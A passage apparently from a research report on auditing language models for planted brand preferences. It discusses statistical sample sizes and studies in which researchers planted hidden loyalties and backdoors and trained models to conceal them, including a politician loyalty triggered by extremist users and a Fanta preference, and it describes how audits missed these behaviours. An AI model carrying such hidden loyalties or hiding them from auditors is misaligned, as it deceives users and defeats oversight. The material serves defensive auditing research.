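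Ignoring the correlation between questions makes results look more precise than they are. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) examined a reading test with several questions about each passage. After accounting for the correlation between questions on the same passage, Miller found a standard error about three times as large as the simple formula implied. An evaluator would need about nine times as many questions to bring the error down to the simple formula's figure.

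An auditor can recover much of the loss by giving both models the same prompts and comparing them prompt by prompt. If "cheapest" favours brand A in both models, the effect cancels out in the comparison. Miller gives a formula for this paired design:

number of prompts = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D + R/K) / (p₁ − p₂)²

D is the variance, across prompts, of the difference between the two models' true rates. R is the randomness of answers to the same prompt, summed over both models, and K is the number of times each model answers each prompt.

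In the 3-point example, the within-prompt correlation is 0.5, so half of the total variance of 0.4311 comes from variation between prompts and half from randomness within them. If the models' rates of favouring brand A have a correlation of 0.9 across prompts, pairing removes nine-tenths of the variation between prompts. A correlation that high seems plausible for a model and a lightly altered copy of it.

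| Design for finding a 3-point tilt | Prompts per model | Answers per model |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts for each model, asked once | 3,760 | 3,760 |
| Different prompts for each model, asked ten times | 2,070 | 20,700 |
| Same prompts for both models, asked once | 2,070 | 2,070 |
| Same prompts for both models, asked ten times | 376 | 3,760 |
| Same prompts for both models, probabilities read directly | 188 | No sampled answers |

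Pairing cuts the number of prompts needed by 45% when the auditor asks each prompt once and by 82% when they ask it ten times. Using new prompts is still more efficient per answer than repeating old ones, but ten repeats are a reasonable choice for an auditor who has only a few hundred good prompts.

The last row requires grey-box access. If the auditor words a question so that the model starts its answer with a brand name, they can read the probability of brand A from the model's output instead of estimating it from many answers. Miller recommends this where possible because it eliminates the random variation between answers to the same prompt. The method doesn't work for a model that reasons at length before naming a brand, and the model's preference in one-word answers may differ from its preference in ordinary advice.

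Miller advises against removing the randomness by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's choices vary, because this changes the behaviour under test. At zero temperature, a model that normally names brand B 45% of the time and brand A 30% will always name brand B, so a tilt that raises brand A to 33% would not change any of its answers.

### How much real recommendations vary

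The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and published audits suggest the true value depends heavily on the prompts and on what the auditor counts. Żatuchin reanalysed data from 250 different questions, each put to three models five times. About 84% of the variation in the number of brands per answer came from differences between combinations of model and question, and 16% from differences between repeats. If 0.84 were used as the within-prompt correlation, an audit with ten repeats per prompt would need about 8.5 times as many answers as it would if the answers were independent. But in Żatuchin's analysis of 50 Gemini answers to five versions of one question about gifts, only 7% of the variation came from differences between the versions, which implies a multiplier of about 1.6.

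Żatuchin therefore recommends running a small pilot to measure the variation before choosing the number of repeats. Żatuchin recommended fixed numbers in an earlier version of the protocol but withdrew them after discovering that they were based on synthetic data. Żatuchin is affiliated with Rankfor.AI, a company that uses the protocol in a commercial product.

The brands recommended can change from one answer to the next even when their number stays the same. In *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) measured this change by dividing the number of brands that appeared in both of two answers by the number that appeared in at least one. The score ranges from 0 for lists with no brands in common to 1 for identical lists.

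| What differed between the two answers | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same prompt again) | 0.50–0.61 |
| The provider of the model | 0.33 |
| The wording, as in "best CRM" and "top CRM" | 0.29 |
| An added detail, such as a region or type of company | 0.14 |

Replacing "best" with "top" or rearranging the sentence changed the recommendations about as much as switching to another company's model. Greater reasoning effort did not make the recommendations noticeably more consistent. The comparison between repeated and reworded prompts is not perfectly controlled, because the repeats used 50 prompts and the rewordings started from about 20 others, but the gap is too large for that to be the likely explanation.

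Jack and colleagues conclude that companies cannot reliably track their visibility by counting how often a fixed set of prompts produces their name. When the rate is near 50%, 30 repeats of one prompt give a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, and the result applies only to that wording. Their criticism applies less to an audit that compares two models on identical prompts, because a wording that favours brand A will usually favour it in both. The auditor still needs many wordings, because a bias found with "best vacuum cleaner" may be larger or smaller with "which vacuum should I buy".

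Recommendations also depend on who appears to be asking. In *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) put ten different descriptions of the user, such as a solo founder or a buyer at a large company, before the same questions. Changing the description lowered the overlap by 0.12 to 0.20, compared with keeping it the same. Category leaders were fairly stable, with 20% to 29% of their recommendations changing, compared with as many as 75% for mid-market brands in one configuration.

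An auditor should therefore give both models the same mixture of users. If the auditor instead tests ten types of user separately, finding a 10-point tilt from a 30% baseline in any one type takes about 600 answers per type from each model, after a Bonferroni correction. Jack and colleagues had at most 80. They reported no estimate for specialist brands because they expected these to appear no more than twice in each set of ten answers.

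Even a large audit can contain little evidence about one brand. The 215 prompts in the 37,000-answer audit covered 19 sectors, or about 11 prompts per sector. If the answers were spread evenly, each of the four model configurations would have answered each prompt about 43 times, giving roughly 490 answers from each that were relevant to a given brand. With a within-prompt correlation of 0.5, these would be equivalent to only about 22 independent answers. Without pairing, the auditor could reliably detect only tilts of about 40 points or more. Jack and colleagues were comparing groups of brands, so they could pool far more data. They warn that the prompt is the right unit for judging differences between models.

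Mistakes in counting can also be larger than the tilt. In the data that Żatuchin reanalysed, the original software recorded the accounting firm EY in 2,912 of 3,750 answers because it matched the letters inside other words. Matching whole words reduced the count to 437. Smaller errors still mean the auditor needs more answers, even when they affect both models equally. If the software overlooks a fifth of all recommendations, true rates of 30% and 33% become 24% and 26.4%, and the auditor needs about 5,130 answers per model instead of 3,760.

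### What a difference leaves open

All these sample sizes are for finding a difference from a reference model, but almost any two models differ if the auditor collects enough answers. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) reports an average overlap of only about 0.35 between the brands that different providers' models recommended for the same prompt. An auditor who used a rival company's model as the reference would therefore find large differences for many brands, whether or not anyone had planted a preference.

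The earlier version of the same model is a closer match, but it may have been unfair to brand A, so a rise from 30% to 33% could be a correction. More answers would make the estimate of the 3-point gap more precise, but they could not show which rate is right.

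## What have audits of deliberately altered models found?

Researchers can test an audit by planting a behaviour in a model and checking whether the audit finds it. They call a model altered for this purpose a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. In these experiments, auditors usually missed a loyalty that appeared only in rare situations. They were much better at finding a strong preference for one brand, but the method that worked best requires access that most auditors don't have. Searches of papers published since 2025 found no experiment that tested an audit on a planted tilt of a few points.

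### A loyalty tied to a rare situation

Lamerton and Roger planted their narrow loyalty in three versions of the open model Qwen-2.5-Instruct, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. The loyalty leads a model to encourage one politician's extremist supporters. In all three versions, it activated in about 70% of test conversations where the user was such a supporter, but in at most 2.5% of those where the user's views were not extreme and at most 1% of those where the user supported a different politician.

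The researchers then audited the models with five black-box techniques:

- asking the model directly whom it serves
- writing the opening words of its answer, which it then has to continue
- writing the opening words of a "hidden" notepad in which the model plans its answer
- dropping the chat format and having the model complete a statement about the assistant's loyalty
- letting the model write the user's messages as well as its own

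For each technique, the researchers wrote ten prompts and collected three answers to each. They ran the audit at five levels of knowledge, with more information about the loyalty in the prompts at higher levels. The table shows totals across the three models.

| What the auditor knew | Answers that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0 of 450 |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0 of 450 |
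| The situation that activates this loyalty | 0 of 450 |
| The politician it benefits | 21 of 450 |
| Both the situation and the politician | 52 of 450 |

When the auditor knew only the politician, the best result for any technique was 17% (five of 30 answers), which came from asking the 7-billion-weight model directly. With so few answers, the true rate could be from about 7% to 34%.

Even these low figures depend on telling genuine answers from false ones, which a real auditor could not do without already knowing the hidden objective. An automated judge flagged 106 answers across all the models in the study, and the researchers rejected 35 after reading them, leaving 71. Models often invent a hidden objective when a question presupposes one, so the researchers counted an answer only if it named the right politician, situation and behaviour.

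Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditing tool that Anthropic published in 2025. One language model talks with the model being audited, following written instructions about what to look for, and another scores the transcripts. The researchers ran 20 sessions for each model at each level of knowledge. At the first three levels, they found no session in which the loyalty appeared. An auditor who knew the activating situation could pose as an angry extremist but would still have to guess which politician to support, since the models responded to only one. When the instructions gave both the situation and the politician, the loyalty appeared in 40% to 50% of sessions.

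The audits did even worse on models trained on the planted examples mixed with a much larger amount of ordinary data. These models still showed the loyalty in at least 55% of matching conversations, but Petri, given both facts, elicited it in only three of 60 sessions.

For comparison, the researchers trained the fixed-trigger backdoor with the sentence about a sunset in the 7-billion-weight model. They measured how it formed but did not report auditing it, so the study does not show which of the two is harder to find. The backdoor sometimes misfired: at one stage of training, 21% of inputs without the trigger also produced the declaration of love for the politician. Much more training reduced this to 1%. If ordinary questions set off a backdoor even 1% of the time, about 300 of them would probably expose it. An auditor might therefore find a hastily trained backdoor without guessing its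 trigger.

### Other politicians as controls

When Petri's instructions included both facts, the unaltered 1.5-billion-weight model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of sessions, compared with 40% for the altered version. Without that comparison, the 40% would have looked like good evidence of a planted loyalty.

This is probably because Petri was instructed to play someone desperate to help the politician by extreme means, and a small model with weak safeguards may comply with anyone who asks forcefully enough. The altered version had also been trained to refuse similar requests that didn't meet its condition, which may be why it complied less often.

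Comparing a suspect model with an unaltered one shows whether training changed the behaviour, but not whom the behaviour favours. To test that, Lamerton and Roger repeated their audit of the 7-billion-weight model, replacing the real beneficiary's name with those of four other politicians. In the prompted answers, they found apparent evidence of loyalty to the real beneficiary 18% of the time and to each of the others 4% to 8% of the time. Without this comparison, an auditor would have attributed the whole 18% to the loyalty, although up to 8 percentage points might have appeared for any politician.

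With 50 answers per name, the uncertainty ranges for these figures overlap. The test conversations give firmer evidence, because the altered models hardly ever activated in them for anyone but the right politician. Swapping the name is also informative only if the behaviour appears reasonably often. When Petri was given the politician's name but not the situation, the loyalty appeared so rarely that changing the name made no clear difference.

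The choice of substitutes matters too. Lamerton and Roger trained another version without the examples of refusing similar requests. It showed the loyalty in 19% of conversations about other politicians, mostly those with similar politics to the intended beneficiary. For one of them, it did so in nine of 17 conversations. An auditor who had used that politician as the control might have concluded that the model had no particular favourite. A planted brand preference could spread in the same way, for example from Fanta to other orange drinks, so an auditor should compare the suspected brand with distant rivals as well as close ones.

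An auditor who knows neither the beneficiary nor the situation could, in principle, try every combination. With 40 possible politicians, 25 situations and 20 conversations for each pair, that would take 20,000 conversations. The search would also fail if the right pair were not on the list. A search for a commercial leaning needs only a list of brands, because any question in the product category activates the leaning.

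### Exaggerating a hidden brand preference

Talaei and colleagues designed their method, Distill to Detect, for an auditor who has no list at all. It produces an imitation of the suspect model in which a hidden preference comes out more openly than it does in the suspect. The auditor then questions the imitation. The method has four steps:

1. Take the base model from which someone made the suspect, and freeze its weights.
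2. Attach a small add-on, called a cartridge. This is a set of adjustable numbers that works like an invisible preface to every conversation. The most effective one was equivalent to a preface of 16 tokens.
3. Run 5,000 general requests through the suspect and through the base model with its cartridge. Compare the probabilities that the two assign to each possible next token, and adjust the cartridge to bring them closer together.
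4. Have an auditing agent question the base model with the cartridge attached.

The cartridge is too small to reproduce every difference between the suspect and its base, so training favours the differences that recur across many requests. A planted preference is one of these, because it shifts the probabilities in the same direction even on unrelated requests. The other effects of the suspect's training are less consistent, and some of them lower the brand's probability on unrelated questions, which helps to hide the preference. The cartridge reproduces the consistent shift but leaves out much of these other effects.

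Talaei and colleagues express this as a ratio. Let b be the suspect's average push towards the brand on unrelated questions, and let d be the part of b that comes from changes the cartridge fails to copy. The imitation's push is then b − d, so

amplification = (b − d) / b = 1 − d/b

Suppose the planted preference contributes +5 and the scattered changes −4, so b is 1. If the cartridge copies all of the +5 but only −1 of the −4, it leaves out −3, and the amplification is 1 − (−3)/1, or 4. A larger cartridge that copied everything would have an amplification of 1. One that was too small would also lose part of the +5. The best size should therefore be in between, and when the researchers tried sizes from 4 to 64 tokens, the effect peaked at 16.

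All this assumes that the hidden preference is one of the largest consistent changes in the suspect model. The researchers checked this on a model they had given a preference for owls. The eight largest patterns of change accounted for 51% of the total difference from the base model, but 86% of the push towards owls.

If a company had also trained the model to speak in a distinctive style, the cartridge might exaggerate that style instead. One experiment partly addresses this worry. The researchers gave the owl model further training on mathematics problems, which raised its mathematics test score from 68.5% to 78.5%. Petri still identified the preference in 28 of 30 sessions with the cartridge. But this preference was extremely strong, appearing in 92% of answers about favourite animals even after the extra training.

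The table shows how often each model preferred Fanta on questions about soft drinks, and how often a Petri session ended with that preference correctly named.

| Suspect model | Preference rate | Sessions succeeding on the suspect | Sessions succeeding on the imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, main experiment | 50% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, planted without using the word "Fanta" | 62% | 30% | 100% |
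| Qwen3-4B | 82% | 8% | 47% |

The model with the strongest preference was the hardest to detect. Petri's questions covered many everyday subjects, and a preference for Fanta shows only if the conversation turns to drinks or the model brings them up unprompted. How strongly a model prefers Fanta when asked about soft drinks is therefore a poor guide to how often a general audit will detect the preference.

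A second auditing agent, the AuditBench Investigator, also did better on the imitation in the main experiment, where its success rate rose from 17% to 67%. Petri's success rate on the owl preference in Llama rose from 37% to 70%.

Petri's normal instructions concern harmful behaviour such as deception, so the researchers wrote new ones. They told Petri that the model had a hidden preference, but not what it was for, and instructed it to ask many short questions, starting afresh after each. This gave Petri some help, because a real auditor would not know in advance that there was anything to find.

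Petri also reported preferences nobody had planted, including one for nuclear energy in roughly a quarter of sessions. An auditor who ran 30 sessions and accepted any preference that came up even once would have a more than 99.9% chance of at least one such false finding. Before the researchers applied their method, Petri named Fanta in 33% of sessions, not much more often than nuclear energy. A rate of 100% would give the auditor a much clearer reason to investigate Fanta first.

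The auditor could then ask both the suspect model and its base about soft drinks. When a preference is strong, finding its subject is harder than confirming it. If the base model mentioned Fanta in 5% of its answers, about a dozen answers from each model would usually be enough to confirm a rise to 50%.

### What the method requires

Distill to Detect needs a model's output probabilities and its base model. A company that hired a contractor to fine-tune an open model would have both, as would someone who downloaded a fine-tuned model whose original is public. Talaei and colleagues leave the black-box case as an open problem. The method also can't find a preference that was already in the base model, because it detects only later changes.

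The kind of add-on seems to matter as well as its size. Other imitations used LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that makes limited adjustments to the weights, at nine sizes. Some of these mentioned Fanta in at least 70% of their answers about soft drinks, but Petri's success rate stayed between 33% and 47%.

Talaei and colleagues attribute the cartridge's advantage to the way they planted the preference. They trained the suspect to imitate a copy of its base model that had been given a short written instruction to prefer Fanta. The cartridge occupies the same place in the model's processing as such an instruction, so it can recreate the instruction's effect directly. The 100% result therefore comes from a test that suited the method unusually well. Talaei and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work less well on preferences planted in other ways, such as through tampered training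 data or direct changes to the weights.

### Comparing the two studies

The 17% and 100% figures don't establish that brand preferences are easier to find than narrow loyalties, because the studies differ in too many ways.

| | Lamerton and Roger | Talaei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden behaviour | Encouraging extreme acts that help a politician | Naming Fanta as a favourite drink |
| Models | Qwen-2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights | Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B |
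| Access | Text only | Output probabilities and the base model |
| What the auditor knew | Five levels, from almost nothing to everything | That a preference existed, but not its subject |
| What the percentage counts | Single answers that revealed the loyalty | Whole sessions that ended by naming the preference |

The difference in the last row is enough to make the figures incomparable. In the Fanta experiment, the agent drew its conclusion from a whole Petri session of up to 30 turns, whereas Lamerton and Roger's 17% refers to individual answers. One genuine answer in six would be more than enough to expose a model if the auditor could recognise it.

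Both teams used Petri, but with different instructions and scoring. The behaviours also differ in how easily they come up, since questions about favourite things lead naturally to drinks, but very few conversations involve a user who wants to commit violence for a particular politician. To separate the effect of the behaviour from the effect of the audit, someone would have to run the same audit on both kinds of model.

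Lamerton and Roger's models could be a difficult case for Distill to Detect, which relies on changes in a model's probabilities on ordinary conversations. The researchers penalised any such change during training, and the probabilities stayed very close to the original ones. Neither study tested the method on these models.

### Earlier tests and what followed

Researchers had planted behaviours in models in order to hunt for them before either study. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models with backdoors that survived the safety training meant to remove bad behaviour. The same year, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues detected such backdoors with linear probes. A linear probe adds up the numbers inside a model as it works, each multiplied by a fixed weight, and the total indicates whether the model is in a particular state. Lamerton and Roger cite this work as a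 reason to try white-box methods on their own models, but note that nobody knows whether probes would catch models trained to resist detection.

A probe of this kind may work less well on a commercial leaning. A sleeper agent switches between two very different ways of behaving, whereas a model that recommends brand A slightly more often might do so through the same processes that produce its other recommendations, with no distinct state for a probe to detect.

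Later work tested white-box tools on a wider range of behaviours. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained not to admit to it. None of the behaviours is a brand preference. The closest are a subtle habit of self-promotion and a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any guess was right.

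| Tools available to the agent | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat plus Petri transcripts, using Petri's standard instructions | 30.9% |
| Chat plus a white-box tool meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat plus a second model that writes many varied openings for the target to continue | 58.0% |

White-box tools helped on average only with the models that were easiest to audit, raising the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. The agent reliably identified self-promotion through chat alone because the behaviour appeared in ordinary answers. A commercial leaning also appears in many ordinary answers, so chat may reveal it too, but only if it is strong enough to notice in a few conversations.

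*AuditBench* also includes models that gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through chat. When the agent could have the target model write large numbers of user messages, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. Many of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed what triggered the behaviour.

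Lamerton and Roger's audit included a similar technique, which revealed nothing until they supplied the politician's name. But their example of the technique opens with a question about secret loyalties. If the models had been free to invent any user, they might have produced some angry supporters of that politician.

How often the agent found a behaviour depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted it. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that learned the behaviour from documents describing it and received the weaker concealment training. The rate fell to 22.2% for models that learned it from example conversations and received the stronger concealment training. This is another reason for caution about the Fanta result, which comes from only one planting method.

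*A new test for if your LLM is subtly manipulating you*, a post on the Rosmine ML Blog, describes an informal experiment with the opposite of promotion. The model Qwen3-8B was trained to avoid PyTorch, a popular machine learning framework, and to use its rival JAX. On 50 test questions, the model never used PyTorch. Leaving out a competitor is harder for a user to notice than praising a product, since the user may not know that the competitor exists.

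The author then applied contrastive decoding, which uses one model to influence another's output. An ordinary model, Mistral 7B, generated the answers, but the software chose wording that was likely for Mistral and unlikely for the suspect model, so wording the suspect rarely used became more common. The combined output used PyTorch 2.85 times as often as Mistral did by itself.

The technique has an advantage over Distill to Detect because it doesn't need the suspect model's base model. It does need output probabilities, and the auditor has to choose questions that involve the hidden behaviour. The post also doesn't report a test with an unaltered Qwen3-8B in place of the suspect model. Mistral and Qwen may differ in how often they use PyTorch, so part of the increase could be unrelated to the planted behaviour.

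Theorists have also proved that, under certain assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no practical test will detect.

### Reading answers one at a time

Another approach is to have a language model read a suspect model's answers and flag any that seem manipulative. Srivastav and colleagues tested this on ten kinds of hidden behaviour, including commercial manipulation. They produced the behaviours through instructions rather than training, and made them obvious to give the judging models a fair chance of detecting them. The figures below are averages over all ten kinds.

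When the researchers told GPT-4.1 which kind of manipulation to look for, it missed 12% of the manipulative answers and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones. Without that hint, it missed 20% and wrongly flagged 19%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 missed 52% without the hint. The newer GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms than GPT-4.1 but missed more of the manipulative answers (27%).

Half of the answers in this test were manipulative. When manipulation is rarer, false alarms soon outnumber real cases. The share of flagged answers that are really manipulative is

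precision = (t × π) / (t × π + f × (1 − π))

where π is the share of all answers that are manipulative, t is the share of those that the judge catches, and f is the share of clean answers that it wrongly flags. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 answers are manipulative. With the hint, GPT-4.1 would catch 88 of the 100 manipulative answers and also flag 990 clean ones, so only about 8% of its flags would be correct.

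A small bias toward brand A is even harder to detect, because no judge, however capable, can tell an extra recommendation of the brand from an ordinary one by reading it.

### Tilts of a few points

None of these experiments shows that an audit can find a planted bias of a few percentage points, and their measurements were too coarse to detect one. Talaei and colleagues measured the Fanta preference with 50 questions, so a rise of 3 percentage points would have changed one or two answers. In Lamerton and Roger's audit, each technique produced 30 answers at a time, so a single answer changed the result by 3.3 percentage points.

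Researchers have reason to choose strong effects, because they need to know that a behaviour is present before they can blame an audit for missing it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) makes this an explicit rule. It drew its test set from 13 smaller *AuditBench* models, and a model qualified only if it showed its behaviour on more than half of the relevant prompts and exceeded an unaltered model by clearly more than 20 points. Seven qualified. A model with a 3-point tilt would have failed the second condition.

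Talaei and colleagues acknowledge that a very weak preference may leave too faint a trace for the cartridge to detect. They add that such a small change is unlikely to affect behaviour much. That may be true of one conversation, but small effects add up over millions of conversations.

A rough calculation shows how much fainter the trace might be. A rise from 5% to 50% multiplies the odds of naming Fanta by 19, while a rise from 30% to 33% multiplies the odds for brand A by about 1.15. Distill to Detect works with the logarithms of probabilities, and on that scale the first change is about 21 times as large as the second. The success with Fanta therefore gives little indication of whether the method would detect the smaller tilt, though a weak push that recurs on every request might still stand out.

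Other statistical tests come closer to the problem but do not cover it. In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) adapted a statistical method to detect, from a model's answers alone, whether someone has steered it towards an ideological position. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tests whether the model behind a service is the one the provider claims, and its experiments include fine-tuned substitutes. Such a test might reveal that a supplier had altered a model, but an auditor would still have to find out whether the alteration favoured a brand.

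A direct experiment would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could plant tilts of, say, 2, 5 and 10 points in copies of the same model and mix them with copies that had received similar training without any tilt. Auditors would examine all the copies without knowing which were tilted. The results would show how often the audit raises false alarms on untilted copies and the smallest tilt it can reliably find. The researchers would first have to confirm the size of each tilt themselves, which for the smallest would take thousands of answers from each model.

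## Which brands do models favour when nobody is known to have planted a preference?

Models have strong brand preferences even when nobody is known to have planted any. They favour familiar brands over unfamiliar ones, American companies over foreign ones in many categories, and sometimes their own developer's products. An auditor looking for a planted preference of a few points has to distinguish it from these existing preferences, many of which are much larger.

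Outsiders usually can't prove that nobody planted a commercial model's preferences, because the company keeps its training data private. Better evidence comes from open models whose developers publish the data and a copy of the model after each stage of training.

### Naming a brand and recommending one

Models usually answer Nike when asked to name a running-shoe brand, but they usually answer Brooks when asked to recommend one. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, looked for this kind of switch in 102 models and 42 product categories, from soda to cloud computing. Each model had to name a brand, choose one, and recommend one. In a fourth version, the model first gave recommendations and was then asked, "Which one would you pick?"

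| Request | Categories where the models' most common answer differed from the brand they named | How often a model gave the brand it usually named |
|---|---|---|
| Name a brand | 0 of 42 | 89% |
| Choose a brand | 6 of 42 | 73% |
| Recommend a brand | 16 of 42 | 57% |
| Recommend, then pick one | 26 of 42 | 31% |

Models mostly named market leaders but mostly picked smaller brands with a specialist following. For example, they named Chrome, WhatsApp and Google but picked Firefox, Signal and DuckDuckGo. Models from different companies largely agreed on which smaller brand to pick, so an auditor can't assume that a preference was planted just because it departs from market share.

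The market leaders still appeared in the answers. In the fourth version, the brand a model usually named was in its list of recommendations 83% of the time, and often came first. But when it was on the list, the model chose it as the final pick only 37% of the time, not much more than the 30% expected from a random draw. An auditor would therefore conclude that models favour Nike if they counted mentions, but Brooks if they counted final picks.

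These preferences seem to come from the models' weights. In a spot check, Parikh gave Claude Opus 5.5 access to web search and asked it the two-step question in all 42 categories. It never searched, and it chose a brand other than the market leader in 25 of the 26 categories where the other models had done so.

### How training can create a preference

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The result, called a base model, can continue a sentence but isn't yet an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example requests with suitable answers. Finally, in preference training, the model learns which of two answers to the same request is better. Parikh studied a method of preference training called direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one.

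Base models can't give advice when asked, so Parikh had the base version of Tulu, an open model, complete sentences instead. Given "If you want a good web browser, I recommend", it continued with Firefox in 13 of 20 attempts. When the sentence began "A well-known web browser is", it continued with Chrome in 10. Pretraining had already led the model to associate Firefox with recommendations and Chrome with being well known.

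To follow the preference through later stages, Parikh gave each version of three open models a list of three brands, including the market leader and the brand that the 102 models had picked. The table shows how probable the picked brand was compared with the market leader alone, averaged over the 26 categories where the two differed.

| Model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | Change during preference training |
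|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 58% | 52% | +24 points |
| Tulu 3 8B | 54% | 58% | +11 points |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 63% | 57% | +16 points |

The preference data contained almost no examples that could have taught this directly. Parikh searched 260,000 pairs of answers used to train OLMo 3 for requests for advice in the 26 categories. The picked brand was recommended three times in the better answer and once in the worse one, so an auditor searching this data would have found almost no sign of favouritism.

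Preference training also changed choices that have nothing to do with brands. When asked to choose a sauce, OLMo 3 7B gave pesto a probability of 5% after pretraining, 27% after supervised fine-tuning and 67% after preference training, while ketchup fell from 72% to 6%. Preference training seems to have taught the model a general idea of what a good choice looks like, which it also applied to shoes and browsers.

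Parikh suspects that this idea comes from judge models, the language models that developers use to decide which answers are better. For example, GPT-4o rated the answers in Tulu's preference data. If it gave higher marks to answers that resembled an enthusiast's advice, Tulu could have learned to favour enthusiasts' brands without seeing those brands in the data.

One test gives this idea some support. Where GPT-4o and Tulu's base model favoured different brands, preference training moved Tulu towards GPT-4o's choice by 8 points (90% interval 2 to 14). But Parikh had to use a later release of GPT-4o than the one that rated the data. Models also tend to favour the same brands, so Tulu might have moved towards GPT-4o's choice for a reason that affects all of them. A judge with unusual preferences would make the test more convincing.

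The timing is also less certain for OLMo 3 7B than the table implies. The table uses the model's output probabilities, but in a related test Parikh had the model write out its picks. The specialist brand's share rose only from 34% to 36% during preference training, then reached 42% after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good answers. An auditor who reads probabilities to save money should therefore check some written answers too.

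All three open models come from one laboratory and share much of their training method. Still, the results show that comparing a model with an earlier version of itself can reveal a large shift towards one brand, even when there is no sign in the training data that anyone intended it. If the judge explanation is right, a preference planted in a widely used judge could also spread to other companies' models without those companies knowing, though nobody has shown this happening.

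### Well-known and invented brands

Popular brands still have an advantage when models mention several brands in one answer. Monaco and colleagues collected 19,200 answers from three AI search engines to questions about sport, fashion and beauty, insurance, and travel. They measured a brand's popularity by how often people in Italy searched for its name on Google. With web search on, the engines mentioned brands in the most popular fifth 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand, and favoured their websites by similar factors when citing sources.

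The comparison covered 1,176 brands that at least one engine had mentioned five or more times, so it leaves out the most obscure companies, which the engines hardly ever mentioned.

Turning on web search did not weaken the effect. A brand with ten times as many Google searches appeared in 0.87 more answers per hundred without web search and 0.89 more with it. One reason may be that the first search query often already includes popular brands. Among the travel brands that GPT-5.5 mentioned, this query included 45% of those in the most popular fifth, compared with 7% of those in the least popular fifth. In insurance, the figures were 8% and 1%.

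Models favoured popular brands somewhat less when the question included a short description of the buyer. Without a description, a brand with ten times as many Google searches as another got, on average, 0.98 more mentions per hundred answers. With one, the difference was between 0.80 and 0.89, depending on the buyer. Auditors who leave out such descriptions may therefore overestimate how much models favour popular brands in real conversations, where people often explain what they need.

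Popular brands may also have better products, so Monaco and colleagues ran their experiment with invented names. Four models ranked five product pages, and only the names on one page changed. With its real brand and product names, the page had an average rank of 3.21, where 1 is the best. With invented names, its average rank was 3.65, which is 0.44 positions worse. Inventing only the product name lowered the page by 0.14 positions, and replacing the real brand with an invented one lowered it by the other 0.30.

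Among real brands, greater fame made no clear difference to a page's ranking. The researchers put the names of two other real brands, one at least four times as popular as the other, on the same page in turn. The page ranked only 0.05 positions higher under the more popular brand, a difference that was not statistically significant. Even under the less popular brand, it ranked 0.19 positions higher than under the invented one.

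Recognition therefore seems to help a brand when the model is given the product information, but additional fame may not. Fame probably matters more when the model has to name brands itself, as in the first study. That would explain why the most popular brands did so well there, although differences in quality could also contribute.

### Brand names as tiebreakers

*Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) reports a much larger effect. Chu and Hou gave three commercial models lists of ten skincare products, one from a real brand such as CeraVe and nine from invented brands. The products had identical prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and ingredients. A model that ignored names would have recommended the real brand about 10% of the time, but these models recommended it in all 670 valid trials.

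The real brand's advantage was easy to overcome. In direct comparisons where the invented brand had clearly better specifications, the models chose the real one only about 3% of the time. Chu and Hou then gave the invented brand a small lead in rating, price, number of reviews or ingredients, one at a time. The models had chosen it between 4% and 6% of the time, and now chose it between 64% and 80% of the time, depending on the measure. They estimate that a lead of 0.075 stars in the customer rating would be enough for the invented brand to be chosen half the time.

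Results varied widely between models around that average. With the smallest rating advantage tested, about a tenth of a star, the invented brand won 92% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o-mini and 83% by Gemini 3 Flash, but only 22% by Claude Sonnet. With larger rating advantages, its win rate with Claude levelled off at about 42%, so a better rating alone did not remove the known brand's advantage with that model.

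Chu and Hou found a similar pattern when they repeated the main skincare tests with USB cables and AA batteries, whose specifications are easier to compare. Skincare might have been a special case, because buyers can't easily judge a cream before they use it. Anker and Duracell won every time when the products were identical, and usually lost when the invented brand had a small advantage.

In most of these comparisons, the brand name worked as a tiebreaker. This also helps reconcile the 100% result with the loss of less than half a position in Monaco and colleagues' experiment, where the five pages described different products, giving the models other reasons to rank one above another.

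A planted preference could also appear only when products are about equally good. Suppose someone trains the vacuum-cleaner assistant to favour brand A only in such ties. If ties make up 20% of questions, and brand A's recommendation rate on them rises from 30% to 50%, its overall rate rises by 4 percentage points. Each extra recommendation would be defensible, because brand A's product was about as good as the others. The developer could also point out that unaltered models use brand names to break ties. In the drug study by Omar and colleagues, advertising similarly influenced choices among reasonable treatments.

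An auditor who suspected this could write questions in which the products were equal. The formula for comparing two rates gives about 90 answers from each model to detect a rise from 30% to 50%, compared with about 2,130 for a 4-point rise spread across all questions. But the competing brands would need to be similarly well known, because a planted preference can't raise brand A's success rate if A already beats an unknown rival in every tie.

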